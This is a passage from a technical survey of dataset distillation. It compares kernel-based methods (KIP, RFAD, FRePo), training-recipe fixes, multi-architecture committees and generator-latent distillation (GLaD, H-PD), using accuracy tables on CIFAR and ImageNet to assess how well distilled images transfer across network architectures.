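The size of the drop depends heavily on how the distilled set was made. These are the scores for 100 CIFAR-10 images, without augmentation:

| Pixels | Labels | Kernel | Finite ConvNet | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened | Fixed | 67.6 | 62.7 | 4.9 |
| Whitened | Learned | 75.6 | 58.9 | 16.7 |
| Not whitened | Fixed | 61.0 | 49.2 | 11.8 |
| Not whitened | Learned | 69.6 | 47.4 | 22.2 |

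(The first drop is 4.9 points here and 4.6 above because the kernel scores come from different checkpoints.)

Learning the labels raises the kernel's accuracy by 8 points or more but lowers the network's by 2 to 4. With learned labels, the accuracy of finite networks eventually falls as KIP continues, whereas with fixed labels it generally keeps improving. Nguyen, Chen and Lee had already seen learned labels hurt performance in 2020, and suggested that the labels overfit to kernel regression. At one image per class, however, learned labels sometimes help. The best network accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 15.7% with learned labels and 10.8% with fixed ones, and on SVHN it was 57.3% and 44.5%.

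On distilled images, ZCA whitening raises the kernel's accuracy by 6 or 7 points and the network's by 11 to 14. The network doesn't get this extra benefit on real data, where whitening all of CIFAR-10 adds 7 points for the kernel and 4 or 5 for the finite ConvNet. The effect is even clearer for SVHN at 50 IPC with fixed labels and augmentation. Kernel accuracy is almost the same with whitening (81.3%) and without it (81.7%), but the network gets 80.5% with whitening and 72.7% without it.

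Nguyen and colleagues don't explain this, but another of their measurements suggests where some of the fragility comes from. They split the kernel matrix of the synthetic images into independent directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength, and measured how much each band of eigenvalues contributed to accuracy. With real photographs, the strongest fifth of the directions contributed most of the accuracy. With images distilled for the ConvNet kernel, the contribution shifted towards the weakest directions. The KIP formula inverts the kernel matrix, which amplifies errors most in the weak directions. A finite network's kernel always differs slightly from the infinite one, so predictions that rely on those directions should degrade most. Nobody tested whether this explains the drop, and the ConvNet images in that measurement were whitened, so the explanation doesn't account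 for the benefit of whitening.

Because of the same inverse, removing one image changes the influence of all the others. Nguyen and colleagues found that KIP sets lose more accuracy than sets of real images when only a random subset remains.

In tests with 500 CIFAR-10 images, the gap between kernel and network narrowed as the network got wider, as the theory predicts. Even a ConvNet with 64 filters per layer beat 60.6%, the accuracy DSA had reached with the same number of images.

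The kernel has no normalization layers. Adding them to the finite network appeared to lower accuracy when the network was trained with squared error, but seemed to help a little with cross-entropy. The kernel formula assumes squared error, so training with cross-entropy already departs from it, and it is somewhat surprising that the images work with cross-entropy at all.

### Optimising over several kernels

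KIP can easily distil for more than one architecture, because only $K$ has to change. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on 100 CIFAR-10 images with three kernels: the ConvNet kernel and those of two convolutional networks without pooling, one with three hidden layers and one with eight. At each step, they updated the images using one of the three kernels, chosen at random.

They then tested the mixed set by kernel regression with each of the three kernels and compared it with sets distilled with a single kernel. On each kernel, the mixed set came a close second to the set distilled with that kernel. Sets distilled with one kernel lost a good deal of accuracy on the other two. The benefit of mixing carried over to finite networks, where images from the mixture did better across the three architectures than images from the ConvNet kernel alone.

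This is about as direct a demonstration as the field has that the architecture in the objective shapes the images. Starting weights play no part in it, and neither do learned labels or augmentation, which Nguyen and colleagues switched off. The same experiment also shows that one set of 100 images can serve several designs at a small cost to each. (Zhou and colleagues had worried that mixing designs might make training unstable. These three are closely related, so the experiment hardly settles that.)

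Nguyen, Chen and Lee had run a broader version with six kernels, fully connected and convolutional, each with one to three layers. Random sampling from all six again did better on average than any single kernel. They also tested a network from outside the family. For this they distilled 100 CIFAR-10 images with five of the kernels and trained finite networks on them, and on 100 real images for comparison:

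| Network | Kernel used in distillation? | Real images | Distilled images | Distilled, 90% of pixels noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | Yes | 24.5 | 43.1 | 37.7 |
| Convolutional, 2 layers | Yes | 26.2 | 43.7 | 37.1 |
| Wide ResNet | No | 27.9 | 33.3 | 23.9 |

The Wide ResNet is the best of the three networks on real images but the worst, by 10 points, on distilled ones. Its poor result on the distilled set therefore can't be due to a general weakness with small datasets, which confounds many ResNet comparisons on CIFAR-10. It gains 5 points from distillation, while the other two gain 17 to 19. The Wide ResNet has shortcuts and batch normalization, which are absent from all five kernels. Sampling kernels evidently gives robustness within the sampled family, but much less outside it.

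In the last column, a random 90% of each image's pixels stay fixed as noise, so KIP can adjust only the remaining tenth. The Wide ResNet lost 9 points under this restriction, and the other two networks lost 5 to 7. If freedom over the pixels were what ties images to a network, the restriction might have been expected to help the Wide ResNet, as the outsider. Random noise is a harsh restriction, though, and much less natural than the ones that later methods use.

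Two simple precautions also reduced how closely the distilled images fit a particular kernel. Nguyen, Chen and Lee used smaller batches of real images (hundreds or a few thousand instead of the whole training set) when they meant to transfer the distilled images, and they stopped after a few hundred steps.

Solved labels transfer less well than the paper's summary implies. Nguyen, Chen and Lee solved labels with a fully connected kernel and used them with a ten-layer convolutional one, then did the reverse. They called the transfer "highly robust", but the transferred labels did only about as well as ordinary labels, so the improvement that Label Solve had achieved with the original kernel was lost.

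### Kernels from finite networks

Later methods keep the regression formula but use a kernel that takes less compute. *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* (2025) writes KIP and its two main successors as the same ridge-regression problem with different choices of $K$.

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Dataset Distillation Using Random Feature Approximation*, replaced the NTK with a related kernel, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. It is the average product of a random, untrained network's outputs on two inputs, and it describes an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer trains. An average over random networks is easy to estimate by drawing some:

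$$\hat K(x,x') = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x;\theta_i)\,f(x';\theta_i).$$

The method, RFAD, passes each image once through each of the $N$ networks, then computes all the kernel values with simple products. The slow part of the computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of synthetic images, whereas KIP has to do a slow calculation for every pair. RFAD also uses a classification loss instead of squared error for the outer loss. Loo and colleagues report accuracy competitive with KIP's, both in kernel regression and in finite networks. RFAD does reintroduce random draws of weights, but they only add noise to its estimate of the infinite-width kernel.

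FRePo gives up the infinite-width limit. For a network with weights $\theta$, let $h(x,\theta)$ be the list of features just before the final layer. Zhou and colleagues use

$$K^\theta(x,x') = h(x,\theta)\cdot h(x',\theta)$$

in the same loss as KIP. This solves for the best last layer on the synthetic images while the rest of the network stays frozen. The features come from a network that has itself been training on the synthetic set, so unlike KIP's or RFAD's they include what networks learn along the way. The price is that $K^\theta$ belongs to one particular set of weights, which is why FRePo needs its pool of networks. The regression also works poorly with few features, which is why FRePo uses a wider ConvNet than most methods.

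On CIFAR-10, finite networks trained on FRePo's images reach 46.8%, 65.5% and 71.7% accuracy at 1, 10 and 50 images per class. Networks trained on KIP's images score 3 points higher at 1 image per class and about 3 points lower at 10 and 50. With FRePo's images, accuracy drops by only 1.1, 2.5 and 2.7 points from kernel regression to a trained network. These drops aren't strictly comparable with KIP's, because Zhou and colleagues computed the kernel score with features from networks already trained on the distilled data, so the kernel and the network had much more in common.

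FRePo and KIP differ most clearly on CIFAR-100 at one image per class, where networks reach 28.7% with FRePo and 15.7% with KIP. FRePo passes 23% after 38 seconds of distillation, while KIP took thousands of GPU-hours. FRePo also learns its labels, but without the damage seen with KIP, perhaps because the labels have to suit a different kernel at nearly every step.

### Later kernel methods

*Dataset Distillation with Convexified Implicit Gradients* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2023) returns to the tangent kernel, but for a finite network. The method freezes the kernel at the network's current weights, which makes the inner problem convex, with a single best solution. The kernel takes every layer into account, as in KIP, without the infinite-width calculation.

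Maalouf, Tukan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets*, asked how many synthetic points kernel regression needs. Their answer depends on the kernel's effective degrees of freedom,

$$d = \mathrm{Tr}\big(K(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}\big) = \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + n\lambda},$$

where $K$ is now the kernel matrix of all $n$ real inputs and $\mu_i$ are its eigenvalues. A strong direction adds nearly 1 to the sum and a weak one nearly 0. Maalouf and colleagues prove that about $d\log d$ synthetic points are enough to come close to the full-data solution. The theorem covers kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, which leaves out the NTKs of ordinary image networks.

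Their proof is more informative about portability than the bound is. They let the synthetic inputs be essentially arbitrary and solve linear equations for labels that reproduce the full-data solution. So for a single known kernel, the labels can hold all the information, just as Sucholutsky and Schonlau could leave their images as random noise when they knew the starting weights. A different kernel would give different equations, which the same labels would generally not solve.

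KIP's closed form requires squared error in the inner loop. Aoyama, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kernel Inducing Points by Duality Gap for Dataset Distillation*, extended the idea to cross-entropy and to the hinge loss of support vector machines (SVMs), which have no such formula. They first train a model on all the real data, giving parameters $\theta^*_{\mathcal T}$. For any synthetic set, they can then calculate a duality gap $G_{\mathcal S}$, which limits how far $\theta^*_{\mathcal T}$ is from the parameters $\theta^*_{\mathcal S}$ that training on the synthetic set would produce:

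$$\lVert \theta^*_{\mathcal T} - \theta^*_{\mathcal S}\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{\lambda}\,G_{\mathcal S}.$$

Lowering $G_{\mathcal S}$ pulls the two together, and no one has to train on the synthetic set to find out where it leads.

Aoyama and colleagues tested this only on pairs of classes. With ten images for each of two CIFAR-10 classes, images distilled for an SVM gave 90.8% accuracy with an SVM and 85.1% with logistic regression, which uses cross-entropy. Images distilled for logistic regression gave 89.7% with either classifier. The images distilled for an SVM therefore lost almost 6 points on an easy task, although Aoyama and colleagues describe the transfer as nearly lossless. Both classifiers used features from the same ConvNet design, so changing the loss function was enough to cause the drop.

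*Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) uses distillation for the opposite purpose, to reduce the computation needed for a given network's kernel. Its analysis assumes that the weights stay close to a fixed reference point $\theta$. Every training step on the synthetic set then moves the weights by some combination of the gradients $\nabla_\theta f(\tilde x_i;\theta)$ of the network's outputs at the synthetic images $\tilde x_i$. The images thus determine which directions the weights can move in, and the labels determine how far they move in each. In a different network, such as a ResNet, the same images have different gradients, so the weights can move in different directions, and nothing in the distillation objective makes those directions useful.

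## Changing the training recipe so that other networks can use distilled data

The easiest way to help other networks use distilled images is to change how those networks train, without changing the images. Zhong and Liu did this with a recipe that makes a deep network behave, during training, more like the three-layer ConvNet used to make the images. On 100 images distilled from CIFAR-10 by trajectory matching, their recipe raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 48.9% to 67.4% and ResNet-50's from 28.1% to 63.8%.

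### Skipping layers at random

The main ingredient is DropPath, an older technique that switches off whole layers at random during training. In a ResNet, it acts on the layers that each shortcut bypasses (the main path). At every training step, DropPath replaces the main path's output $x$ with

$$\mathrm{DropPath}(x) = \frac{m}{p}\,x,$$

where $m$ is 1 with probability $p$, the keep rate, and 0 otherwise. When $m = 0$, only the shortcut carries the signal, so the network is one block shallower for that step. Dividing by $p$ keeps the average output the same, which allows the complete network to run at test time with DropPath turned off. Training therefore covers many shallow sub-networks, and the finished network works roughly like an average of them.

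A constant keep rate did harm. With $p$ fixed at 0.5, ResNet-18's accuracy on FRePo's 100 images fell from 55.6% to 46.2%. Zhong and Liu therefore vary $p$ in three phases:

1. At first $p$ is 1, so the whole network can learn some basic features. (The paper gives the length of this phase as 500 epochs in one place and 50 in another.)
2. Then $p$ drops by 0.1 every 500 epochs until it reaches 0.5.
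3. From epoch 3,000 to the end at epoch 4,000, $p$ is 0.8, which makes the network more stable while training converges.

An epoch here is a single batch of 100 images, so the schedule is shorter than it sounds.

VGG and AlexNet have only one path, so dropping a layer would cut off the signal. The recipe therefore adds a virtual shortcut around the layer, which carries the signal only when DropPath removes that layer. At all other training steps, and during testing, the network is an ordinary VGG or AlexNet.

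Some of ResNet's shortcuts also had to change. Where a block halves the resolution, the standard shortcut keeps only one value from each two-by-two square. This loses a lot of information when only the shortcut is used, so the new version keeps the largest of the four values. The change added 0.7 to 1 point of accuracy for ResNet-18 trained on FRePo's images.

### A small teacher for a larger student

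The second ingredient is knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Engineers normally use it to transfer what a large network has learned to a small one. On distilled data the small ConvNet is the better network, so Zhong and Liu reverse the roles. They train a ConvNet on the distilled images, then train the larger network on the same images with the loss

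$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(y_s, y_t) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y_s, y).$$

The first term measures how far the student's class probabilities, computed from its outputs $y_s$, are from the teacher's, computed from $y_t$. The second is the usual classification loss on the label $y$. The temperature $\tau$ (here 1.5) flattens both sets of probabilities, so that the less likely classes count for more, and $\alpha$ (here 0.5) balances the two terms. The teacher is meant to complement DropPath by giving all the random sub-networks the same target, since any one of them may be poor on its own.

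The remaining changes are to the optimiser and the augmentation. The recipe uses Lion, an optimiser that takes only the sign of each weight's update. The learning rate restarts whenever the keep rate changes. The recipe applies two random distortions, such as cropping and rotation, to each image, or four when there is one image per class. Trajectory matching's own recipe applies one.

### What each part adds

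The table gives test accuracy in percent on trajectory matching's 100 images. The last three rows all include the changes in the second row.

| Recipe | ConvNet | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | VGG-11 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.6 | 48.9 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 28.1 |
| New optimiser, schedule and augmentation | 65.0 | 51.3 | 60.7 | 56.0 | 39.8 |
| With DropPath | – | 60.7 | 59.2 | 57.6 | 47.5 |
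| With the teacher | – | 61.4 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 49.9 |
| With both | – | 67.4 | 68.3 | 67.1 | 63.8 |

For ResNet-50, DropPath alone adds 7.7 points to the second row and the teacher alone adds 10.1, but together they add 24. The interaction is even stronger for AlexNet and VGG-11. The teacher alone lowers their scores by 7 or 8 points, but the teacher and DropPath together raise them above ConvNet. Zhong and Liu suggest that a teacher helps little when its architecture differs greatly from the student's. That doesn't explain why the teacher helped ResNet-50, which is the least similar to ConvNet. On FRePo's 100 images, the teacher alone helped all four networks.

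When ResNet-18 trains on FRePo's images, the full recipe adds 11 points. About half of that gain comes from changing the optimiser and augmentation alone.

Zhong and Liu compare other networks with ConvNet's baseline of 63.6%, which puts ResNet-50 slightly ahead at 63.8%. But ConvNet reaches 65.0% with the new optimiser and augmentation, so ResNet-50 is still 1.2 points behind when both networks use them. Results on larger problems are similar. On CIFAR-100 at 10 images per class, ResNet-50 rises from 22.5% to 38.5%, level with ConvNet, and on Tiny ImageNet it rises from 11.2% to 21.8%, just above ConvNet's 20.1%.

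These results do not by themselves show that the images now work in other networks, because the student also learns from ConvNet. This teacher was trained only on the 100 distilled images, so it adds no further real data. But it gives the student a ConvNet's response to every distorted copy of every image, and the images were made to produce the right responses in a ConvNet.

The rows without a teacher are a better test of the images. There ResNet-18 reaches 60.7%, which is 4.3 points behind ConvNet's 65.0%, where the baseline gap was 14.7. ResNet-50's gap falls from 35.5 points to 17.5. On FRePo's images, the gap for ResNet-18 falls from 7.4 points to 0.8. The images and their labels are the same throughout, so most of ResNet-18's deficit, and about half of ResNet-50's, came from how the networks were trained. (DropPath also makes the networks shallower during training, and so more like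 ConvNet, which means that the comparison isn't purely about training.)

The recipe also helps with real photographs. Without it, ResNet-50 trails ConvNet by 4.9 points after training on 100 real images, but with the full recipe both ResNets overtake ConvNet. The benefit levels off or reverses above about 2,500 images, because the ConvNet teacher is then too weak for its students. At that point, a ResNet-18 teacher improves ResNet-50 further. Much of the gain is therefore a general improvement in training large networks on little data. Such an improvement can close the gap on distilled images without removing whatever made that gap so much wider than the gap on real images.

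Zhong and Liu attribute the improvement to smoother optimisation. They found that the loss surface around the trained ResNet-18 is flatter with the full recipe, mostly because of DropPath. They also acknowledge that the recipe is applied only after distillation, so the distilled data remain as specialised as before.

An engineer doing architecture search needs the candidate networks ranked in the right order, and closing the gap does not ensure this. With the full recipe at 10 images per class, AlexNet comes first and ResNet-50 last, although ResNet-50 clearly beats ConvNet when real data are plentiful. ResNet-50 comes first on DATM's 5,000 images, with 87.9% against ConvNet's 83.3%, but it was already ahead there without the recipe.

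### Copying the distillation network's features

A teacher can supply more than class probabilities. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, whose tests of normalization layers appeared earlier, also proposed a method called ELF, short for "evaluation with distillation feature". It starts with a ConvNet trained on the entire real dataset. This ConvNet processes each distilled image $\tilde x_i$, and ELF stores the output of its last convolutional block, $F_i$. ELF then divides the new network $M$ into a front and a rear section, at a point where its own features have the same shape as $F_i$. The new network trains on the sum of three losses:

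$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(M(\tilde x_i), \tilde y_i\big) + D\big(F_i, M_{\text{front}}(\tilde x_i)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(M_{\text{rear}}(F_i), \tilde y_i\big)\Big].$$

The first is the ordinary classification loss for the label $\tilde y_i$. The second uses $D$, a measure of mismatch, to train the front section to reproduce ConvNet's features. The third trains the rear section to classify images from ConvNet's features.

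With the 100 images that trajectory matching distilled from CIFAR-10, ELF raised the accuracy of an instance-normalized ResNet-18 from 44.7% to 55.1% and of VGG-11 from 49.0% to 61.2%. ConvNet reached 63.5% without ELF. On CIFAR-100 at 10 images per class, ResNet-18 rose from 26.4% to 38.5%, close to ConvNet's 39.6%. The gains varied more with other distillation methods. On DSA's CIFAR-10 images, the same ResNet-18 rose only from 42.0% to 42.3%.

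Nearly all the benefit comes from copying the features. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, ResNet-18 reached 37.4% accuracy with only the front-section loss added and 27.8% with only the rear-section loss added. Without the ordinary classification loss, accuracy fell to 17.3%.

ELF's ConvNet differs from Zhong and Liu's teacher in an important way, because it has trained on all the real images. Its features can therefore pass on knowledge of the real data that the distilled images lack. One of the control experiments by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gives an idea of how much. They distilled CIFAR-100 to 10 images per class with a wide ConvNet, then supplied features from either a ConvNet or a ResNet-18, each trained on the full dataset. Accuracies are in percent:

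| Network trained on the distilled images | No features | ResNet-18's features | ConvNet's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 43.7 | 34.1 | 48.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 28.0 | 32.6 | 40.3 |

ConvNet gains 4.9 points from the features of a trained ConvNet, even though the architectures match. ResNet-18 trails an unaided ConvNet by 15.7 points without the features and by 3.4 with them. When both networks receive the features, the gap is 8.3 points, so ELF removes about half of the original gap.

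The ConvNet features are also much more useful than ResNet-18's, even for training another ResNet-18. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues call the ConvNet features "bias-free" because the network that computes them learned from real images. But the choice of network should matter far less if the distilled images were equally informative to every trained network. The table suggests that much of the information in these images is available only when a ConvNet processes them, and ELF gets around this by using a ConvNet to compute the features.

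The method also has practical drawbacks. It requires either storing the features along with the images or passing on the trained ConvNet. A ConvNet trained on all of CIFAR-10 classifies about 87% of the test images correctly, so anyone who received it would already have a better classifier than the ones ELF produces. However, ELF works about as well with features from a ConvNet trained for fewer epochs, which take less computation to obtain.

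### Mixing architectures during distillation

Both methods so far leave the images unchanged. The more direct remedy is to distil with several architectures, so that the images can't depend on the peculiarities of one. Zhou, Nezhadarya and Ba warned that this might make training unstable, and kept FRePo's pool of networks to a single architecture.

Zhou, Zhong and Chen (2024) encountered this instability in *Improve Cross-Architecture Generalization on Dataset Distillation*, when they used gradient matching and drew each new network's architecture at random from a pool. With ConvNet, LeNet, AlexNet and VGG-11 in equal shares, distilling CIFAR-10 to one image per class failed. Five test networks scored between about 10% and 14%, when random guessing would score 10%.

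At 10 images per class, the pools gave these accuracies in percent:

| Architectures in the pool | MLP | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, LeNet, AlexNet and VGG-11 equally | 24.6 | 17.1 | 12.6 | 25.4 | 11.2 |
| ConvNet 90%, the other three 10% | 28.6 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 31.6 | 13.6 |
| ConvNet 90%, variants of ConvNet 10% | 30.8 | 25.1 | 28.3 | 35.5 | 19.3 |

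AlexNet reached only 12.6% on images made with the equal pool, which included AlexNet, compared with 21.8% on images made with ConvNet alone. Mixing thus made the data worse even for a network in the mixture. The best pool consists almost entirely of ConvNets, with occasional variants that have a different activation function, normalization layer or type of pooling. KIP's successful mixtures of kernels also combined closely related designs.

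It's doubtful that even the best pool made the images more portable. In their main experiment, Zhou, Zhong and Chen compared it with ConvNet alone. The pool raised accuracy by between 1 and 2 points for the MLP, LeNet and AlexNet, but slightly lowered it for VGG-11 (from 30.1% to 29.6%) and ResNet-18 (from 15.4% to 15.2%). Those two networks improved only with knowledge distillation from a ConvNet teacher, which raised VGG-11 to 35.5% and ResNet-18 to 19.2% without the pool.

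Even the small gains are uncertain. VGG-11 gets 29.6% with the best pool in the main experiment, but 35.5% with what appears to be the same pool in the comparison of pools. Perhaps the second experiment also used a teacher. ResNet-18's baseline of 15.4% is suspiciously low, since Zhao, Zhang and colleagues got around 40% from ResNet-18 with DSA, a closely related method. A poor training set-up for ResNet-18 could easily hide an effect of the pool.

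*Towards Model-Agnostic Dataset Condensation by Heterogeneous Models* (Moon, Kim and Park, 2024) addresses the conflict between architectures. Some networks produce much larger gradients than others, which lets them dominate the changes to the pixels, so the method rescales the gradients to make every network contribute equally. The networks may also represent the same image quite differently, so the method has them learn from each other during distillation to keep their representations close. A related method, MetaDD, tries to separate the features that all architectures share from those that vary between them. The survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* credits both methods with better transfer but still lists dependence on the architecture among the field's open problems.

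### Several teachers on ImageNet

Mixing networks has worked better in the methods that follow SRe²L. These methods use frozen teachers, which give the images a steadier target than networks still learning from the unfinished images. G-VBSM (2024) used several teachers and weighted them equally.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Distillation via Committee Voting*, weight the teachers by how useful they are. Their committee has five members: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, and two small networks designed for phones, ShuffleNet-V2 and MobileNet-V2. They first distil a separate dataset with each member, train a student on it, and record the student's accuracy on held-out real images, $\alpha_i$. For the final dataset, they draw two members at a time and change each synthetic image $\hat u$ to lower

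$$\mathcal{L}(\hat u) = \sum_{i} \frac{e^{\alpha_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j/T}}\;\mathcal{L}_i(\hat u),$$

where both sums run over the two members drawn, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss that member $i$ would use alone, and $T$ controls how strongly the better member dominates. Drawing three members at a time gave slightly worse results.

On ImageNet at 10 images per class, they compared the committee with SRe²L++, which uses ResNet-18 as its only teacher. Accuracies are in percent:

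| Student | In the committee? | One teacher | Committee | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 43.1 | 49.5 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 47.3 | 57.0 | 9.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | Yes | 46.7 | 54.7 | 8.0 |
| MobileNet-V2 | Yes | 37.1 | 45.6 | 8.5 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | Yes | 22.9 | 30.6 | 7.7 |
| ResNet-101 | No | 51.2 | 57.2 | 6.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | No | 50.2 | 58.3 | 8.1 |
| RegNetX | No | 53.4 | 60.9 | 7.5 |
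| Swin-Tiny | No | 28.3 | 39.2 | 10.9 |

Committee members and outsiders both gain about 8 points on average. If the images had only adapted to five architectures instead of one, the members should have gained more than the outsiders. Three of the four outsiders are convolutional networks similar to the members, but the fourth, Swin-Tiny, is a vision transformer, and it gains the most of any student. Its gap to ResNet-18 narrows from 14.8 points to 10.3. Every student improves, including ResNet-18, which was previously the only teacher, so only part of the improvement comes from portability.

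Most of the gain comes from using several teachers. For ResNet-18, weighting the teachers equally gives 48.2%, and weighting them by usefulness adds 1.3 points. Preparing the weights takes 84.7 hours on ImageNet, but later runs can reuse them.

The committee also produces the soft labels, so the images and the labels improve together. In one experiment, Cui and colleagues changed only the labels. Their teachers contain batch normalization, which at test time normally uses statistics saved from real photographs. These statistics don't fit the synthetic images well, so the researchers recomputed them from each synthetic batch during labelling. This raised ResNet-18's score from 42.5% to 49.5% with the committee and from 38.5% to 43.1% with the single teacher. With the committee, better labels for the same images added 7 points, more than the 4 points gained by replacing the single teacher with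 the committee under the original labelling method.

The choice of teacher can matter more still. The method in *Taming Diffusion for Dataset Distillation with High Representativeness* generates its images once, with a pretrained image generator, and any trained classifier can then label them. The table gives the accuracy of three students on ImageNet at 10 images per class, for labels from six different teachers:

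| Student | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 | MobileNet-V2 | ShuffleNet-V2 | VGG-11 | DeiT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.2 | 30.6 | 42.3 | 44.7 | 38.3 | 28.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 50.3 | 42.0 | 54.0 | 56.3 | 43.3 | 36.8 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.4 | 31.8 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 37.8 | 26.5 |

Each student's accuracy varies by 17 to 24 points depending on the teacher, even though the images stay the same. Sharing the student's architecture gives a teacher no great advantage. ShuffleNet-V2 is the best teacher for all three students, and EfficientNet-B0 does 14 points better with ShuffleNet-V2's labels than with labels from another EfficientNet-B0. ResNet-18 beats MobileNet-V2 by 0.8 points with ResNet-18's labels but trails it by 5.3 points with ShuffleNet-V2's. The choice of teacher can therefore change the size, or even the sign, of a cross-architecture gap measured with teacher labels.

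## Distilling in the latent space of an image generator

Using a committee of teachers changes which networks shape the images, but the optimisation can still set every pixel freely. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2023) suspect that this freedom produces fine patterns that suit only the distillation network, so they limit it in *Generalizing Dataset Distillation via Deep Generative Prior*. In their method, GLaD (Generative Latent Distillation), a pretrained image generator produces the images, and the optimisation changes only the generator's input.

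### Passing the loss back through the generator

An image generator is a network that turns a set of numbers, called a latent, into a picture. GLaD uses StyleGAN-XL, which is a generative adversarial network (GAN). During its original training, the generator learned alongside a second network that tried to tell its pictures from real photographs. GLaD freezes the trained generator $G$ and defines the synthetic set as

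$$\mathcal{S} = \{G(z) : z \in \mathcal{Z}\},$$

with one latent $z$ for each image. At every step it generates the images, computes an ordinary matching loss $\mathcal{L}$ in a ConvNet, and updates the latents using the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathcal{Z}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathcal{S}}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{S}}{\partial \mathcal{Z}}.$$

The first factor is the gradient that an ordinary method would apply to the pixels. The second describes how each latent number affects the pixels, so the images can change only in ways the generator allows. The result is still a set of images, so people can train networks on it without the generator.

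### Freedom and realism

StyleGAN-XL builds a picture in a series of blocks, and a list of numbers called a style code adjusts each block. Cazenavette and colleagues first tried optimising only the style codes. This kept the pictures realistic, but they couldn't change enough to lower the matching loss sufficiently.

They therefore cut the generator at block $n$, discard everything before it, and optimise the features that enter that block, together with the style codes used from there on. They call this the F$n$ space. An early cut leaves most of the generator between the latents and the pixels, so the pictures look fairly natural, while a late cut leaves so few layers that the optimisation is almost as free as with raw pixels.

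For trajectory matching, accuracy on unseen architectures was highest at F12, an intermediate layer, and decreased at earlier and later layers. The best layers for gradient and distribution matching were F16 and F20. The resulting images are not realistic, and Cazenavette and colleagues don't think ideal distilled images would be realistic either.

### Accuracy on ImageNet subsets

The main experiments used ten subsets of ImageNet, each with ten classes, at a resolution of 128 pixels. Cazenavette and colleagues distilled each subset to one image per class with a five-block ConvNet, then trained AlexNet, VGG-11, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on the result. These are the average accuracies over all ten subsets, in percent (the gaps come from unrounded averages):

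| Matching method | What is optimised | ConvNet | Four unseen networks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Pixels | 38.6 | 25.4 | 13.2 |
| Trajectory | Latents (GLaD) | 37.2 | 29.0 | 8.2 |
| Gradient | Pixels | 33.3 | 27.9 | 5.4 |
| Gradient | Latents (GLaD) | 34.2 | 29.8 | 4.3 |
| Distribution | Pixels | 29.5 | 19.2 | 10.3 |
| Distribution | Latents (GLaD) | 31.2 | 22.4 | 8.8 |

GLaD raised the average for the unseen networks on every subset with every matching method. ConvNet, the original architecture, did worse only with trajectory matching, losing 1.4 points on average and at most 3.1. With the other two methods, ConvNet improved about half as much as the unseen networks did, so some of GLaD's benefit there comes simply from better images.

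The size of the remaining gaps means little, because ConvNet also beat the other four networks when they were all trained on all the real images. Its lead averaged about 13 points on the five subsets for which Cazenavette and colleagues report this training, perhaps because nobody had tuned the training settings for each network. The change in the gap is more informative, and it is large only for trajectory matching.

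The choice of layer probably didn't inflate the results, although they compared layers by accuracy on five of the ten subsets in the results. For trajectory matching, the gain is bigger on those five (4.4 points, against 2.8 on the rest), but they are also easier subsets. As a share of the accuracy above guessing, the gain is 22% on those five and 26% on the others.

The averages don't show how much the results differ between networks. In *Dataset Distillation in Latent Space*, Duan, Zhang and Zhang (2023) reran GLaD on the bird subset at 256 pixels, and nearly all the benefit went to ResNet-18. With trajectory matching, ResNet-18 rose from 18.7% to 39.6%, but VGG-11 rose by only 0.9 points and AlexNet lost 1.0. AlexNet lost almost 5 points with each of the other two matching methods.

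On CIFAR-10 at one image per class, GLaD raised the average accuracy for unseen networks from 24.1% to 28.0% with trajectory matching. ConvNet's accuracy fell sharply, from 46.3% to 35.5%, according to Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2024) in *Hierarchical Features Matter*. They note that GLaD's released code lacks the augmentation and settings that trajectory matching normally uses on CIFAR-10, so the generator may not account for the whole drop. The gain for unseen networks is doubtful for a similar reason. ResNet-18 reached 30.2% with GLaD and 23.4% without it, but Zhong and Liu got 37.2% from ResNet-18 on ordinary trajectory-matching images, before applying any of their remedies.

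### Searching every layer

Zhong and colleagues argue that the best layer depends on the dataset and the matching method, so their method, H-PD, tries each layer in turn. It optimises the latents at the first layer for 100 steps, passes the most promising version to the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. It selects that version by comparing the features that a pretrained network computes from the synthetic and real images. It then chooses among the layers by the accuracy of networks trained on the synthetic images.

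For trajectory matching on five of the ImageNet subsets, the average accuracies were:

| What is optimised | ConvNet | Four unseen networks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 47.1 | 30.3 | 16.8 |
| One layer (GLaD) | 45.0 | 34.7 | 10.3 |
| All layers in turn (H-PD) | 50.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |

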